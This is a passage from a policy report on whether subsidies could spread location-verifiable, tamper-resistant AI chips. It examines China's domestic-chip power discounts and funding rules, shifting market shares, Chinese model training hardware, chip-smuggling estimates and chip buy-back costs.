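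None of the four programmes had many recipients whose business depended on breaking the condition. A doctor who exaggerated his use of electronic records gained an incentive payment, while a smuggler who fakes the location of 1,000 chips keeps hardware worth $25 million at H100 prices, and perhaps more in China. Self-declarations and occasional audits were good enough for most hospitals and schools, but a government would need at least site inspections like the FCC's for distributors in high-risk countries, along with a much larger penalty for refusing an inspection.

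## What happened when China tied subsidies to the choice of chip?

None of those four American programmes paid for AI chips, but China has tied public money for data centres to the chips inside them. This makes it the closest large case to a governed-chip subsidy, although China required only that the chips be Chinese and did not require a way to check where or how they ran. Chinese suppliers now have about half of the market, but most of the country's leading developers still seem to train their best models on Nvidia hardware. Bans and import limits probably did more than the subsidies to change what companies bought.

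### Cheaper power and a rule on state funding

Two measures became public in the first week of November 2025. In one, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres, cut the power bills of large ones by up to half if they ran on domestic chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. Data centres that used foreign chips got no discount. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with an industrial average of 9.1 cents in the United States. Local governments also offered cash, sometimes enough to cover about a year of a data centre's operating costs.

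The discount followed complaints from technology companies. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips in September, and that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent then faced higher electricity costs because domestic chips are less efficient. Many recipients were therefore already barred from buying those Nvidia chips, so the discount compensated them for obeying a ban, much like the FCC's payments to rural carriers that had to remove Huawei equipment.

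In the other measure, Chinese authorities told new data-centre projects that had received any state funds to use only domestic AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

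The rule had a very wide reach because most Chinese data centres have received state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of it for AI data centres since 2021. Beijing could add the condition to money it was already spending, which is the cheapest arrangement in the adoption model. It could also change the terms after a project had begun, which the US Commerce Department cannot do without the company's consent.

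Reuters reported one case in which the rule clearly changed a decision. A private company with state funding had planned to put Nvidia chips in a data centre in the north-west, but it suspended the project before breaking ground instead of immediately switching to Huawei chips.

### Does cheap power make up for a weaker chip?

Chinese chips need about 30 to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules. If a data centre running H20s paid 100 million yuan a year for electricity, the electricity for the same work on domestic chips would cost 130 to 150 million yuan at full price, or 65 to 75 million at half price.

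| Discount on power | Bill if domestic chips use 30% more | Bill if domestic chips use 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130% of the H20 bill | 150% |
| 20% | 104% | 120% |
| One-third | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% |

The full discount therefore more than covered the cost of a data centre's extra electricity, though a smaller discount might not have. The efficiency gap is probably wider against Nvidia's newer chips. If a job took twice as much electricity on domestic chips, a data centre paying half price for power would only break even.

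Electricity is a small factor in the choice of chip, though. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, reported for the state-run Global Times that one Huawei Ascend card running DeepSeek's models earns about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. If the card, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 2 kilowatts and the discount is 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves 0.8 yuan an hour, less than 1% of the revenue. A card that was 1% faster would earn its owner more than the discount saves. Even if a typical card earned only a tenth as much, the discount would be worth about 7% of its revenue.

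The power discount leaves several larger disadvantages uncompensated:

- **Speed.** Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. The buyer has to pay for and maintain the larger system.
- **Software.** Developers know Nvidia's programming tools and have been reluctant to leave them. Moving a training run to another chip takes engineers' time and risks delay.
- **Supply.** An abstract from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher and research firm, lists low manufacturing yields and an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory among the limits on Chinese chipmakers.

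Limited supply weakens any subsidy to buyers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, cheaper power can change who gets the chips or let Huawei charge more, but it cannot increase the number of Huawei chips in use that year.

Some of the money may also not reach the companies that choose the chips. Chinese technology companies typically rent computing from data-centre operators, so an AI developer benefits from a lower power bill only if the operator passes on the saving.

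Cheap power was still a sensible thing for the provinces to offer. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) points out that China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips, the reverse of the American position.

### Chinese chips gained half the market

Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2022. By 2025 its share was 55%, or about 2.2 million chips, and Chinese companies had 41%, according to data from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%. Four other Chinese suppliers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had 19%.

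Together, those five Chinese companies held 47% of the market, and IDC tracks six more. In July, Li reported for DIGITIMES that domestic chips had passed half of the market (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

Estimates of foreign suppliers' share of the market differ. IDC puts it at 59% in 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce, another research firm, puts it at 34% for the same year and expects 21% in 2026. The two firms may define the market differently, but both show a large shift in one year. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that IDC did not say which products make up the 34% share it gives Nvidia, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300.

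The shift could partly reverse. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with US export rules, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. By comparison, the whole Chinese market took about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. The power discount was meant to benefit these three companies, among others, but they evidently still want Nvidia's products when they can get them.

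### What do the leading developers train on?

Chinese chips have done much better at running finished models, which is called inference, than at training them. Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) reported that domestic chips were widely used for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model and takes the most computation.

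More direct evidence came in November from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an investigation by Will DePue. A developer starts a model by filling it with random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on the chip that generated them. Traces of the pattern survive training, and DePue recovered them from models with public weights, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

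| Developer | Model | Evidence on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell fingerprint |
| MiniMax | M3 (June 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell fingerprint |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July) and K3.1-Pro (November) | Nvidia Blackwell fingerprint |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | Nvidia Blackwell fingerprint |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest models DePue could read | Fingerprint of Nvidia's older Hopper generation |
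| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | No Nvidia fingerprint; reportedly a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips |
| China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | Reportedly 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips |

Earlier models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. All four companies released their first models matching Blackwell chips after November 2025, so they moved to newer Nvidia hardware while Chinese governments were paying data centres to avoid it. DeepSeek may have begun training V4 before the subsidies, but Ant released a model matching Hopper in August 2026 and one matching Blackwell in October.

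The fingerprint shows which chip created a model's starting values, and training the model on a different chip would be odd, though possible. The fingerprint does not show where the chip was. A Chinese developer could have rented Blackwell chips in another country, where neither the power discount nor the state-funding rule would apply.

Meituan and China Telecom have shown that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance also pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. China Telecom is state-owned, so its choice is weak evidence of how a private company would respond to a subsidy. Meituan is better evidence because it is private and trained its model on a very large domestic cluster.

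Frontier training needs few chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that the Blackwell-matched models each needed roughly 500 to 3,000 GPUs for two to three months. The upper figure is about 0.15% of the AI chips shipped in China in half a year. A subsidy can therefore change half of a national market without affecting the training runs a government cares about most. If a governed-chip programme reported only its market share, it could miss those runs without anyone noticing.

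Chinese officials accept much of this division. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s, a stronger Nvidia chip than the H20, for training. They wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, according to a report in The Information that AsiaOne cites. Nvidia leads in training partly because the government did not want its policy to hold back the country's best developers.

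### How much did the subsidies do?

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to US export restrictions, the need for import approval and Beijing's promotion of local chips. The subsidies are only one part of that promotion.

The timing suggests that they were not the main cause. IDC's annual and half-year figures together give a rough picture of shipments before and after November 2025:

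| Period | Nvidia chips shipped in China | Huawei chips shipped in China |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 million | Over 300,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1 million | About 500,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 |

The Huawei figure for the second half of 2025 is the full-year total of about 812,000, from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, minus the first-half figure. Much of Huawei's growth seems to have come in that half-year, most of which passed before Reuters and the Financial Times reported the subsidies. Nvidia's sales were already falling and fell faster afterwards, which fits the state-funding rule but also the September ban and tighter import approvals. IDC may not have defined the market identically in both reports, so small differences in this table mean little.

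The effect of import approval is the easiest to isolate because, for a time, Washington allowed a chip that Beijing held back. The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had cleared ten companies, according to AsiaOne. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

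That stockpile is nearly as large as Nvidia's total Chinese sales in the first half of the year. If another 600,000 Nvidia chips had entered China in that half-year without displacing any others, Nvidia's share would have been about 49% instead of 34%. So import approval alone can change market share by about as much as supporters of a subsidy might want to credit to the subsidy.

Prices also show how strongly some buyers prefer Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan for each chip and its share of the server. On the assumptions used above, the power discount is worth about 7,000 yuan a year per card, so it would take more than a century to add up to that price.

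The effects of US export controls are harder to separate from the rest. The controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which made domestic chips more attractive, and they gave Beijing a reason to want independence from American suppliers. They also limited the equipment Chinese chipmakers could buy, which held back domestic supply. Shipment figures combine all these effects.

No one can yet separate the effects of the state-funding rule from those of the September ban, because both applied to many of the same companies within weeks of each other. The power discount looks more promising to study because only some provinces offered it, so researchers could compare data centres in Gansu with similar ones in a province without it. But the provinces were already competing for large projects, so a rise in domestic chips in Gansu might only mean that companies had built there instead of elsewhere.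 Researchers would need to know which chips each data centre bought, and there seem to be no public records of that.

### The summons over location tracking

The Chinese government has also reacted directly to the idea of governed chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and hand over supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

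The regulator gave two grounds in its statement (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*).

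The proposal for location checks caused trouble by itself, since Nvidia had not announced any for the H20. Advocates in Washington had argued that location verification would be easy to add, and the Chinese regulator cited much the same argument as a reason for suspicion. The regulator mentioned remote shutdown as well as tracking, so a chip designer that added only tracking might still face suspicion over remote shutdown.

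This partly supports Nvidia's fear of losing foreign sales. Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and the tracking allegation may have been a convenient justification. Beijing's later limits on the H200 reflect a broader concern about depending on American technology. The buyers seem much less worried, since they ordered 3 million RTX Pro cards more than a year after the summons.

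The objection came from the Chinese government, which can block imports, so paying Chinese buyers to accept the feature would not have solved the problem. Governments friendlier to Washington may react differently, as the UAE did when G42 volunteered for location checks. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Nvidia may have to add location verification to the chips it legally exports to China, and the Chinese regulator could then repeat its complaint, this time about a feature that exists.

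## Can subsidies reach the buyers who matter most?

Outside China, most buyers can choose whether to accept governed chips, but those with the most computing need public money least. The table divides buyers into five groups. The shares do not add up to 100% because the groups overlap and because some estimates are based on who owns the chips and others on where the chips are.

| Buyers | Rough share of AI computing | Need for public money | Alternatives | Likely response to a conditional subsidy |
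|---|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier developers and cloud companies | 71% belongs to five cloud companies | Low | Chips they design themselves | Accept cheap checks, refuse anything that slows training |
| Allied governments and universities | Under 3% for the main European, British and Indian programmes | High | Few | Accept |
| Buyers who can choose US or Chinese chips | Under 10% | Varies | Chinese chips or rented computing | Compare the two offers as a whole |
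| Chinese developers | 10–15% | Low | Domestic, smuggled or rented chips | Accept only if Beijing allows it |
| Smugglers and the buyers they supply | About 3%, mostly now in China | None | Other routes into China | Refuse, or take the money and cheat |

Holders of chips already sold appear in all five groups. A government could offer them an update or buy their chips back.

### American developers and cloud companies

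Epoch AI calculates that the five largest cloud companies raised their share of the world's AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably use less than half of the world's total, but that could change within a few years.

The five cloud companies matter most for verifying training runs, and their budgets are far larger than any likely subsidy. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and these companies presumably account for most of it. If workload attestation slowed every chip by 5%, a government that compensated the industry by funding 5% more equipment would spend about $50 billion a year, as much as Congress provided in total for factories and research in the CHIPS Act.

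Nvidia is just as hard to influence with money. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, which works out to about $1.27 billion a day.

| Sum | Amount | Time Nvidia takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All CHIPS factory awards by July 2026 | $31.7 billion | 25 days |
| TSMC's award | $6.6 billion | 5 days |
| Seven letters of intent, July 2026 | $874 million | 16 hours |
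| Britain's promise to buy start-ups' chips | £100 million (about $130 million) | 2.5 hours |
| Engineering a tamper-resistant chip (high estimate) | $200 million | 4 hours |
| 500 landmark servers for a year | $12.5 million | 14 minutes |

A grant of a few hundred million dollars is too small to persuade Nvidia to build tamper-resistant chips that it thinks will drive customers away. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter, so it doesn't need a grant to fund them.

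The cloud companies can also design chips to meet their own needs. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Google would receive 3.2 million a year. If each is worth $10,000 (an assumption), a 5% slowdown would cost Google $1.6 billion a year, more than the $500 million design credit in the STAR Act example. Google would probably accept a credit that required firmware attestation, which it already uses, but turn down one that required slower training.

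A legal requirement looks more practical than a subsidy for frontier AI companies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, which makes it easier to focus on them than on thousands of start-ups and academics. Inspecting those few companies would cost a regulator far less than paying them to adopt governed chips voluntarily.

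### Allied institutions and undecided buyers

Universities and public laboratories in allied countries depend on public money and have few alternatives, so they would probably take up a subsidy more than any other group, even though subsidizing them does the least to reduce risk.

Companies in countries that buy from both the United States and China are a more promising target. Many of these countries have little computing of their own. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whose 2024 study Gomes cites, found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs. The United States and China hosted 49 of those regions, and the rest of the world hosted 52.

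For these buyers, a subsidy has to compete with the Chinese offer as well as cover the cost of the feature. Suppose a telecoms company wants 2,000 governed American chips at $25,000 each, or $50 million. A Chinese supplier offers the same computing power from 3,000 weaker cards at $14,000 each, or $42 million. The US government would have to offer about $4,000 a chip to match that price, even though location checks cost only about $12.50 a chip each year. A Chinese state bank could then offer a cheaper loan, and the two governments would be bidding against each other.

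Chinese suppliers cannot make many such offers yet. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate implying that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2026, and Chinese developers probably want most of them. For now, a buyer that dislikes monitoring may be more likely to rent computing abroad or buy a smaller system.

Gomes argues that restrictions alone push demand towards offshore clouds and smugglers, and that subsidised access to monitored clouds would keep more of it where auditors can see it. Gomes gives fairly good evidence for the first claim, including a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, but the second is still a prediction.

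Some of these buyers may accept monitoring without a subsidy because they want to be official Nvidia partners. Cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### Chinese developers

Estimates of China's share of AI computing vary. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that put China's share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 15%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, described below, implies that there were about 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world total.

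The US government charges these buyers instead of subsidising them. When BIS opened a route for H200 exports in January 2026, it required the chips to pass through a US testing laboratory so the government could collect a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran report that exporters also had to identify the chips' users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The government could turn that tariff into a conditional subsidy. The tariff on a $25,000 chip is $6,250. If BIS wanted tamper-evident chips, the government could cut the rate to 15% for chips with that feature, saving the buyer $2,500 per chip. The laboratory could check each chip for the feature as it passed through.

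Chinese developers might well accept governed chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in recent months.

Beijing is still the bigger obstacle, and a tariff cut would not change that. Tang and Tran write that Chinese regulators have sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, reportedly at a ratio of 70 to 30. They warn that each addition to US monitoring gives China another reason to build its own supply.

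### How many chips do smugglers move?

The figure of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 comes from CSET's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, in which Tavenner attributes it only to "one estimate". The closest match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median estimate of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a less likely source because its estimate, as reported by Epoch AI, is 452,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 378,000 chips.

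Both estimates build on earlier work by CNAS (2025), which estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
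| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It began with indictments and news reports, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. If 100,000 chips reached China in known cases, and those were 80% of all smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000. If they were 10%, it would be a million. Epoch AI considered shares across that range, with a median of about 25%.

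For its other method, Epoch AI started with sellers inside China. It assumed that 38 to 150 vendors were active in 2024 and that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added chips that buyers arranged to import without a vendor. This method gave a somewhat higher total. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on known cases.

Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which offers a partly independent check. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the largest case on Epoch AI's list, the gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. This is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands but does little to narrow the range.

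Two alleged schemes account for more than four-fifths of the chips in the known cases. In one, US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list have not been proven in court.

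Smaller purchases are easier to miss. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, often as part of much larger contracts. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has not supplied a better number. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). But he did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

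### Why payments to buyers miss smugglers

Smugglers earn far more per chip than any plausible subsidy would pay, so they would not give up that profit for $1,000 a chip. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker obtained about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a margin of about $26,500 per chip. In another, the margin was about $10,400 per chip on 4,800 chips.

The final buyers have no reason to help. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese company can buy them without breaking local law. The company could not claim an American subsidy without admitting it had the chips.

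Megaspeed's history suggests that private lenders could sometimes reach buyers that subsidies cannot. McGuire writes that the company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and then received billions of dollars in financing, which it used to buy chips. If its lenders had required every chip to answer location challenges, they might have noticed quite early that 50,000 chips were missing. A government could encourage banks to add this requirement to loans for AI data centres, at almost no public cost.

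However, buyers can easily avoid a condition set by one supplier or lender. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire says Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

### How money could still help

Paying designers to put a governance feature into every new chip could affect these buyers indirectly, because a smuggler who bought a chip in Malaysia would get the feature too.

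The market's growth makes this approach more powerful. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued and every chip had the feature from a certain date, older chips would make up about 40% of the world's AI computing a year later, 16% after two years and 6% after three. (This assumes that nobody retires the older chips, so their share might fall even faster.)

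It would therefore be worth paying to get governed chips on sale sooner. Suppose designers would sell tamper-resistant chips from 2030 without help, but public research money brought the date forward to 2029. At the start of 2032, ungoverned chips would then make up about 6% of the world's computing instead of 16%. That would be a very good return on a few hundred million dollars, if the money did save a year.

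O'Gara and colleagues give another reason to start early. Hardware takes so long to design and produce that governments cannot wait to fund research until they need a feature. They suggest creating a set of tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use.

A rough calculation shows when that option is worth its price. By the earlier estimates, tamper resistance might add up to $400 to the cost of a chip, half for engineering and half for parts. Suppose a later treaty required it, and governments would otherwise have to replace each $25,000 chip. If the chance of such a treaty is 10%, the feature saves an average of $2,500 a chip, well above the $400 cost, but if the chance is 1%, it saves only $250. These figures slightly overstate the feature's value, because designers might build the wrong one or attackers might break it before the treaty arrived.

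Chip designers could also benefit from the features themselves. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Nvidia's terms of service forbid some uses of its cheaper gaming chips, and customers have broken those terms by linking the chips together to train AI. A feature that enforced the terms would protect sales of Nvidia's more expensive chips. This gives Nvidia some reason to build one, but it also makes a subsidy less necessary.

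### How the money could be wasted

The case against subsidies is strongest when they go to buyers. If all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from $25,000 chips, the company would sell about 17 million a year. A $1,000 credit on each would cost $17 billion a year, more than half of what Commerce has awarded for factories since the CHIPS Act. If the five largest cloud companies bought 71% of the chips, they would receive about $12 billion of that. The true number of chips is probably lower, because newer ones cost more and the revenue includes networking equipment. But most of the money would still go to some of the world's richest companies, whose data centres are easy to find.

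A feature in new chips would also not affect chips already in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. By Unemployment Labs' figures, a recent Chinese frontier model needed only a few thousand Blackwell chips. The existing stock could therefore support many such training runs if developers could gather enough chips in one place.

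Buyers who don't want governed chips could get computing power in other ways. Tang and Tran expect tighter rules on rented computing to push some companies towards buying hardware, including from smugglers. Stricter conditions on new hardware could also push companies back towards renting, or raise the price of older, ungoverned chips.

They also describe how a developer could avoid a usage threshold by splitting one large job across ten clusters, since each part might stay below the level that triggers a report. The regulator could cut the threshold to a tenth, but it would then collect reports on many ordinary researchers and start-ups.

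Paying chip designers instead of buyers would keep the subsidies from going to cloud companies, but Nvidia can already pay for the work with four hours of revenue. Universities, security laboratories and start-ups that develop tamper-resistant parts have a better claim to the money because they lack comparable revenue.

### Can governments pay to fix or buy back old chips?

A firmware update is the cheapest way to add location checks to chips already in use. IAPS puts the cost at under $1 million for several years. It rises to about $80 million for a million chips over three years if the budget also covers the engineering, landmark servers and site visits costed earlier.

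The update might take more work for older chips. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that Nvidia's location software appeared to cover only Blackwell-class chips, although researchers had demonstrated the method on the H100.

The owners who matter most would refuse the update. A designer could make refusal less attractive by bundling the checks with faster software or security fixes. Someone with smuggled chips might then have to choose between running old software and reporting the chips' location.

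Nobody can add tamper resistance to a finished processor, but a technician could put the server that holds it in a sealed enclosure. If the enclosure and the technician's visit cost $500 to $2,000 per chip (an assumed range), sealing a million chips would cost $500 million to $2 billion. This might make sense for a few large clusters under a treaty, though it would slow repairs.

Buying chips back would cost much more.

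| Purchase | Price per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips that data centres are retiring | $5,000 (assumed) | $500 million |
| All chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | $25,000–51,500 | $5 billion–56 billion |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (20.2 million H100-equivalents) | $5,000 (assumed) | $101 billion |

The lower price for the smuggled chips is what legal buyers paid in several of Epoch AI's cases, and the higher price is what the broker with 2,000 chips charged. The total is so uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many chips there are. The cost could be even higher today because the unofficial price of H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

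Few Chinese owners would sell anyway. They paid extra because they could not easily get more chips, and Beijing could stop the chips from leaving. The owners most willing to sell would be those with broken or outdated hardware.

A generous offer could even increase smuggling. If the government paid $51,500 for a chip that cost $25,000 in Malaysia, traders would buy new chips, claim that they had come from China and sell them to the government. Smugglers could also take more risks, knowing that the government would buy any chips they failed to sell. To prevent this, the government could pay less than the legal price and accept only chips whose serial numbers showed that the designer had sold them before a cutoff date, announced after it had passed. It could also refuse to pay anyone who could not prove a lawful purchase. Those rules would exclude nearly all the smuggled chips along with the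 smugglers.

A buy-back makes more sense for chips that legal owners are about to discard. Tang and Tran report that American data centres were already retiring H200s in early 2026, when they were still in demand in China. A government could pay owners to destroy those chips or to sell them only to registered buyers. It would have to act before dealers bought the chips and ownership became harder to trace. A law requiring owners to report every resale would cost less, and the government could then pay only in the few cases where an owner had no safe buyer.
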